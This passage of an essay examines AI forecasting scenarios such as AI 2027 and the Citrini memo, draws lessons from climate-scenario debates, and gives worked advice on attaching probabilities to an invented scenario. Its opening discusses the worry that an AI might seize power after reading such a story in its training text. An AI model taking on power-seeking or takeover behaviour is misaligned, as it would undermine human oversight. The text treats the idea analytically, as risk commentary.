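Kokotajlo gave little weight to the worry about training text. If a company's AI would seize power because it had read a story, he said, the company understands so little about its own system that something else would probably go wrong. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where you should remove the raccoons but still not board the rocket. This is a good reason not to trust such a system, but it doesn't show that the story is harmless, because a careless company might deploy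 the system anyway.

The other worry was that AI companies might use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, or cite China and less careful rivals as reasons to cut corners on safety. He took this more seriously, and said it kept him up at night a bit. But he expected the companies to find some other justification without the scenario, so he doubted that it made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also thought the benefits were worth the risk, because people who see where AI is heading may try to avoid the danger.

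These two answers seem to conflict, because if the scenario is too weak to change what companies do, it may also be too weak to change what everyone else does. Kokotajlo can reply that the two audiences began with different expectations. He says that many people at AI companies already expect something like *AI 2027*, so they learn little from it, while the public and most officials had never heard the argument. That is reasonable, but Menon and Zhang's results suggest that telling the public about an early date may not achieve much.

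His case is stronger for officials, since a few readers in the right posts could change a policy on their own. But a senior official who takes from the story only that China is close behind could also do more to start a race than thousands of worried readers could do to stop one. It is hard to say whether the scenario has helped or hurt so far, because the companies and the two governments were already competing when it came out.

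### A scenario and a stock market fall

In February 2026 a different scenario made the financial news. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Companies lose revenue and replace more workers to save money, and people who have lost good salaries can't pay their mortgages. American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

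The memo appeared on a Sunday and spread quickly. On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell 823 points, or 1.66%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.04% (Towfighi, *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*). Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Fortune (2026), also counted the memo among the causes.

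The fall that day had other causes too. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and he announced new ones of 15% over the weekend. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* notes that new AI tools had also been worrying investors before the memo appeared. While the market was still open, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* named AI as the main reason for the fall, but he meant worries about AI in general rather than this memo in particular.

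Losses were concentrated in the sectors that the memo described, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026). This pattern points to AI more than to tariffs, but it doesn't show how much was due to the memo and how much to the new tools, which threatened some of the same companies. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, but said only that the memo "may have played a role". The Financial Times, also quoted by Fortune, wrote that an expensive market had been "looking for an excuse to fall".

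Investors could have sold without finding the story likely. If they valued shares by the average of the possible outcomes, a rise of less than three percentage points in the chance of a 38% crash would be enough to lower prices by 1%. Some may have sold without believing the story at all, because they expected others to sell. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the memo ignored basic economics.

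Citrini's crisis depends on people losing their jobs and spending less, so the fall in share prices did not make the scenario come true. Lower share prices could still hasten or delay the crisis. A software company whose shares have dropped might replace staff with AI sooner to protect its profits. If investors instead became less willing to pay for new data centres, AI would improve more slowly, and the memo would have helped to delay the crisis.

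## How should forecasters state the uncertainty of a scenario?

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. People who write AI scenarios can learn from this dispute because it has lasted long enough to show how readers use scenarios without probabilities.

### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Their developers built them around four storylines, which combined a more global or more regional world with a focus on either economic growth or society and the environment. The IPCC described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and said that it had no best guess among them. It highlighted six that its developers considered "equally sound", but not necessarily equally likely. In one of the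 six, the world emits about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another about 30 billion.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that officials can't decide how to respond to a risk without some idea of how likely it is. According to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008), he thought experts should supply the probabilities, even subjective ones, because they can judge them better than the people who use the scenarios.

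Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the scenarios' developers, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. They argued that societies are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study, and that probabilities invented in ignorance would only hide the uncertainty. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to give probabilities for things they can't measure.

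One of Schneider's fears came true within weeks. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper needed probabilities to calculate how much the world might warm, so they gave every scenario they used the same weight. The result of equal weighting depends on how the scenarios' developers happened to divide up the future. Three of the IPCC's six highlighted scenarios belong to a single storyline, about a global, growth-minded world, so equal weights would give that world a 50% chance.

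### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Readers made a more serious mistake with RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which coal use grows fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that about nine in ten scenarios without new climate policy had lower emissions. Yet many people took it for "business as usual", the most likely future if governments did nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenario and the climate scientists who used it.

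In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that it was within 1% of the world's total emissions to that point and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Critics replied that some newer, lower scenarios fitted near-term emissions better. A good match so far is weak evidence about 2100, because scenarios that end far apart can start close together.

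In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely futures but opposed the request for probabilities. They warned that a single set of best estimates could give officials a false sense of certainty and lead to expensive corrections later. Flood defences, for instance, can take a long time to plan and then have to last more than 50 years, but estimates of sea-level rise differ widely after 2050. They recommended that planners start with steps that make sense in many scenarios and decide in advance which warning signs should make them change their plans.

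Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) had already set out the method behind this advice in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They start with a policy and test it in many simulated futures, whereas analysts usually agree on probabilities first and then rank policies. They then identify the futures in which the policy does badly and ask how likely those would have to be for another policy to be better. For a port deciding whether to pay extra for an adaptable berth, that threshold might be a 25% chance that trade will shift. The managers then need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 25%.

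This is a good way to use probabilities sparingly. Lempert and colleagues accept that the usual method is probably better when scientists can define a problem tightly or when there is little room to hedge. But their method is for people choosing a policy. Someone who reads about RCP8.5 in a newspaper has no policy to test and mainly wants to know whether to expect that scenario.

People would have found it harder to call RCP8.5 "business as usual" if "higher than nine in ten comparable scenarios" had always appeared beside its name. That percentile still would not have given that reader the scenario's probability, because modellers don't pick scenarios at random from possible futures.

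### The position in 2026

In April 2026 the developers of the next generation of climate scenarios dropped the old high-end emissions levels. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that these levels "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. President Trump responded on 17 May by writing "GOOD RIDDANCE", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. He also said that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

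A worst-case scenario isn't wrong just because something better happens. But this defense was hard to make for RCP8.5 because people had described it for years as the expected future. That description also made progress hard to measure. The new scenario for current policies ends about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5, but Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of the difference to better policy and technology. The rest exists because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5.

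The new scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that studies that estimate such probabilities depend on methods and personal judgements that much of the field does not share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to find the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. This amounts to a rough ranking of the scenarios by probability.

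The final set in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) has seven scenarios, with central estimates of warming in 2100 from 1.6°C to 3.3°C. The one that keeps 2025 policies in place is named "medium", and many readers will probably repeat the old mistake by treating it as the most likely, although its developers warn against this. *Global-Change Scenarios*, an earlier review for the US Climate Change Science Program, describes how users given an odd number of scenarios tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident projection. Some developers therefore always provide an even number.

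### Which parts of a scenario need numbers?

Scenario planners outside climate research have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, and Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, considers the question far from settled. *Global-Change Scenarios*, which gives the most useful answer so far, concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main result is a single quantity, such as emissions, and weakest when the scenario is a complex story. It adds that probabilities become more valuable as the audience grows. Unlike a few officials who work closely with the developers, most people in an audience of thousands can't ask them how likely something is.

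A scenario forecast about AI predicts both a date and a sequence of events, and it may reach a million readers. Forecasters should therefore give a full probability distribution for the date, which is a single quantity, and at least rough probabilities for the main events.

The main objection to giving a scenario a probability is that it is unclear which outcomes would count as the scenario happening. If the government "takes control" of a company in the story, for example, readers may not know whether officials joining the board would be enough. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests attaching the probability to all futures that resemble the story, which works if forecasters say what counts as a resemblance. Another objection is that readers should judge the likelihood for themselves. They can do that whether or not forecasters give a number, and the forecasters usually know more about the scenario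 than anyone else.

In 2008, Van Vuuren and colleagues compromised by giving a range of emissions within each of the IPCC's storylines but no probability for the storyline itself. They produced the ranges by running an energy model 750 times with varying assumptions about income growth, oil reserves and other inputs. Someone writing about AI could similarly give one range of dates for a world in which companies race and another for a world in which governments restrain them. That would be enough for a planner who has to prepare for both, but authors who present one world as their best guess also need to say how likely it is.

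### An invented scenario

Suppose a group of forecasters publishes a scenario called *The Handover* in December 2026. In it, AI can do research as well as the staff of a leading AI laboratory by the end of 2028. Within two more years, it outperforms the best human experts in every field. The American government then takes control of the company that built it.

The group first has to turn these events into claims that someone could check. It says the first milestone has arrived when AI, working alone, matches the laboratory's average researcher on at least half of 40 projects, each of which would take a person three months. Outside judges compare the results without knowing who did the work. The group then gives its estimates:

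| Event | Chance if the earlier events happen | Chance that the story is still on track |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the research milestone by the end of 2028 | 40% | 40% |
| A fast takeoff follows within two years | 50% | 20% |
| The government takes control of the company | 20% | 4% |

The full story has a 4% chance of coming true, while its headline claim, the research milestone by 2028, has a 40% chance. Readers who see only the 4% may think that the group hardly believes its own forecast, while those who see only the 40% may think that a government takeover is nearly as likely as not. The group should publish both figures and state what each refers to.

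The 20% in the last column also needs a label. It is the chance that a milestone is reached by the end of 2028 and a fast takeoff follows. The total chance of a fast takeoff is higher, because one could also follow a milestone reached after 2028.

### Numbers beside words

The group might prefer to call a government takeover "unlikely". Some readers would take that to mean a 5% chance, which would make the whole story 1% likely, while others would take it to mean 30%, which would make it 6% likely.

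The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people understand these terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". In every sample, putting a numerical range beside the word brought answers closer to the intended meaning and helped people distinguish between the terms. The study did not test whether this would lead to better decisions.

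Forecasters also convey more information when they state a probability as a number rather than in words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that Tetlock helped run. They rounded each probability to a coarser category, such as those intelligence analysts express in words, and scored the forecasts again. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and neither extreme probabilities nor short time horizons explained the difference.

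Replacing numbers with words can make a forecast less accurate for its readers. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% to half of her questions and 30% to the rest. Her average Brier score will be about 0.26, where lower is better. If she calls all of these events "unlikely" and her readers take that to mean 17.5%, they can't tell the remote possibilities from the fairly serious ones, and their average score will be about 0.29.

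Most of the tournament's questions closed within months, so these results don't prove that anyone can distinguish a 40% chance of an AI milestone from a 45% chance. Forecasters who can't make such fine distinctions should round to the nearest 5 or 10 points. Readers still learn more from a rounded number than from the word "unlikely".

### A date with a spread around it

When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they usually give one that is far too narrow. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tests a method for correcting this, called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates). The possible answers are divided into intervals, and people give the probability that the truth lies in each. In three experiments, the ranges that the researchers calculated from these probabilities contained the truth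 more often than the ranges people gave directly. People who had used SPIES once also gave better ranges when they went back to giving them directly.

The method seems to work by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise leave out. The authors of *The Handover* might fill it in like this for the research milestone:

| When AI reaches the milestone | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
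| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 22% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 18% | 70% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 7% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2028, but the median is late 2029. If the chances are spread evenly within each period, the 80% interval runs from about July 2027 to about 2055, with a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The table gives a 70% chance of a date between 2027 and 2032, although the forecasters might have said 90% before filling it in.

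Readers who find a 28-year interval useless can use a narrower one if they accept more risk of being wrong. The middle half of the distribution, for example, runs from about spring 2028 to 2035. Publishing the whole table lets readers choose the range they need and shows the 8% that no interval of dates can express.

Haran and colleagues used questions whose answers people could soon check. Nobody has shown that the method makes forecasts of AI milestones better calibrated, and it still depends on the intervals that the organisers choose. If the organisers had divided the years before 2030 into months and put all later years in one row, people might well have given the early dates more weight, as the doctors did with the diagnoses on their list.

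### Contrasting futures and "none of these"

A spread of dates doesn't show how the other futures differ from the one in the story. The group could describe several of them in a page each and divide 100 imagined futures among them:

| Future | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| *The Handover*: milestone by 2028, fast takeoff, government takes control | 4 |
| Milestone by 2028, fast takeoff, company stays in charge | 9 |
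| Milestone by 2028, then several years of slower progress | 18 |
| Milestone later or never, because research is hard to automate | 32 |
| Milestone later or never, because war, law or lack of money slows the work | 15 |
| None of these | 22 |

Since these futures exclude one another and the last row covers everything else, the numbers have to add up to 100. This guards against the mistake Tetlock's experts made about Canada. Nine of the 22 futures in the last row still include the milestone by 2028, so the probability of the headline claim remains 40%.

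Nobody can calculate the right probability for "none of these", but people tend to set it too low because they underrate possibilities that a list doesn't name. Forecasters can roughly check their figure by counting how many older sets of scenarios on the same subject failed to include what happened. If two sets in ten failed, a 5% probability for "none of these" would be hard to defend. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future may lie outside the range of their climate scenarios, but they don't say how likely that is.

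### How solid is the number?

Two forecasts of 40% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one forecaster knows of 100 similar cases, 40 of which succeeded, and another knows of five, two of which succeeded. Both put the chance that the next case succeeds at 40%. If it does, the first forecaster's estimate rises to about 41% and the second's to 50%.

Readers can't see this difference in the number itself, so the forecaster has to describe it. IPCC reports state likelihood and confidence separately, with confidence based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. *The Handover* might have two years of test results to support its 40% and almost nothing to support its 20% for a government takeover. If anything from 5% to 40% would also be acceptable for the takeover, *The Handover* should give the chance of the full story as between 1% and 8%.

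This also partly answers Lawrence and colleagues, who worried that a single set of probabilities would create false certainty. Lempert and colleagues similarly argue that people tend to treat any distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even when it summarises little more than assumptions. Adding a range and a sentence about the evidence won't prevent this completely, but false certainty also arose around RCP8.5, which was published without probabilities.

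### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may worry that an interval of 28 years will make them look ignorant. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a similar fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, they presented figures on subjects such as migration and global warming with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall occurred when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all.

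These were mostly figures about the present or the past. A range of a few thousand around last year's migration figure may sound careful, but "some time between 2027 and 2055" may sound like a refusal to answer. Weather forecasts are a closer comparison. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the predicted temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature.

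People in that experiment soon learned how each forecast turned out, so they could see that the probabilities were informative, whereas readers of an AI scenario have to wait years. Until someone tests such readers directly, the evidence suggests that a numerical range is unlikely to reduce trust in the forecaster much, and that a vague caveat is riskier.

### Questions that someone can score

The wait can be shorter if the forecaster also predicts smaller events along the way. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting this way. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, then work out the early signs of each one. They turn these signs into clusters of precise, dated questions, and forecasters give a probability for each question. The answers show which scenario is becoming more likely and how good the forecasters are. Flood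 planners can use Lawrence and colleagues' warning signs to decide when to act, but those signs aren't used to score anyone's forecasts.

*The Handover* could use the question "Will AI match the researchers on at least 10 of the 40 projects by the end of June 2027?" Suppose the group thinks there is a 70% chance of this if the full milestone will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance if it won't. The forecast then has to change as follows:

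- If the answer is yes, the chance of the milestone by 2028 rises from 40% to about 61%, which is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18).
- If the answer is no, it falls to about 22%, which is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.42).

Publishing these numbers in advance makes a bad result harder for the group to explain away and shows which questions are worth asking. Whether AI companies will raise more money next year is easy to score, but the answer will hardly change the forecast if it is almost certainly yes in either case.

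Scoblic and Tetlock argue for question clusters using examples, and they report no experiment showing that agencies planned better with them. The method may also be less useful for AI, since short-run questions did little to settle the long-run disputes in the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects. A cluster can test the early part of a scenario fairly well, but there may be no useful early signs of the politics that would follow a fast takeoff.

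### A statement to go with the story

The group now has everything it needs for a short note on the first page of *The Handover*:

> This story is one way AI could develop. The chance that events follow it in outline is about 4%, though anything from 1% to 8% would be a reasonable estimate. Its main claim, that AI will match the average researcher at a leading laboratory by the end of 2028, has a 40% chance of being right. The median date for this milestone is late 2029, with an 80% chance that it falls between mid-2027 and 2055 and an 8% chance that it comes after 2060 or never. If AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2028, there is a 50% chance that it will outperform the best experts in every field within two years. If both happen, there is a 20% chance that the American government takes control of the company. The 40% estimate rests on two years of test results, while the 20% estimate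 is mostly guesswork. These figures allow for wars, new laws and a loss of funding. The 40% will rise to about 61% if AI matches researchers on 10 of the 40 test projects by the end of June 2027, and fall to about 22% if it doesn't.

The sentence about wars and laws is easy to leave out, but readers need it to compare forecasts. Suppose there is a 15% chance that such an event slows the work enough to rule out the milestone by 2028. One forecaster assumes no interruption and says 47%, while another allows for interruptions and says 40%. They agree, because 85% of 47% is about 40%, but without the sentence readers would think they disagreed.

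The note is about 200 words long. It omits most of the contrasting futures and the explanation of how the group reached its estimates, which belongs in a supplement. A longer note would be more complete, but fewer people would finish it.

### Titles, and caveats that nobody reads

Many people will see only the title. *The Handover 2028* would give them a date that the group thinks is probably too early. The title of *AI 2027* had much the same problem for most of its authors. Leaving out the year avoids this, but a year makes a title memorable and gives critics something definite to check. If the group wants a year, the median is easier to defend than the most likely date, since many readers will assume the year is a median anyway.

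Short labels can mislead people as much as titles can. "Business as usual" misled people about RCP8.5 far more than its technical name did, and "medium" may do the same for its successor. Before publishing, forecasters could spend an afternoon showing the title to a few dozen people who know nothing about the project and asking what they think the scenario predicts.

People who repeat a scenario's story often leave out its caveats. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes in detail a scenario of sudden climate change that consultants wrote in 2003 for an office in the American defence department. In the story, North Atlantic currents largely shut down around 2010, Europe cools by 6°F by 2020, and hunger and violence create 400 million migrants. The consultants acknowledged that the scenario pushed the limits of plausibility, and meant it as a sketch of the worst case. When the press got hold of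 it in 2004, a British newspaper used it to attack American climate policy, and later reports suggested that the government had suppressed it. The office had to explain that the scenario was only a speculative study by consultants. Similarly, Citrini opened its memo by saying that it was not a prediction, but people still cited its story to explain a stock market fall.

*Global-Change Scenarios* recommends presenting an extreme case together with several middling ones, so that the extreme case is harder to quote alone. A forecaster can also put the probability in the same sentence as the claim, as in "AI has a 40% chance of matching researchers by the end of 2028." A journalist who copies only that sentence will still report the uncertainty. If the sentence were "AI matches researchers in 2028," with the uncertainty explained on the next page, the quote would leave it out.

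The story itself could also include probabilities. *The Handover* has three main turns, so its chapters could open with the chance that events have followed the story so far, falling from 40% to 20% to 4%. This would interrupt readers, partly on purpose, because absorbed readers are less likely to stop and object. It might also spoil a good story and lose some of its audience. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make better estimates when a scenario's chapters include these probabilities.

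### A public record of changes

A forecast that changes needs a log, so that readers can see what moved and why. Every entry should give the same quantity, measured in the same way. The log for *The Handover* might look like this after seven months:

| Date | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 40% | First forecast |
| March 2027 | 34% | Corrected an error in the test data |
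| July 2027 | 55% | AI matched researchers on 12 of the 40 projects |

The March entry corrects a mistake, and the July entry reflects new evidence. Together they raise the forecast by 15 points, but someone who saw only the first and last figures would not know that the group had made a mistake.

The July figure is 55% rather than the 61% in the original note because the group was by then starting from 34%. The yes answer raised the odds by the same factor the group had promised. Readers can check this only if the group keeps its old notes online.

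A log on the same page as *AI 2027* would have helped journalists compare the right figures. A log should also record changes in definition, such as a decision to shorten the tasks that AI must be able to do to reach a milestone. Otherwise a forecaster can bring the date forward by making the milestone easier, and readers will think that AI progress has sped up.
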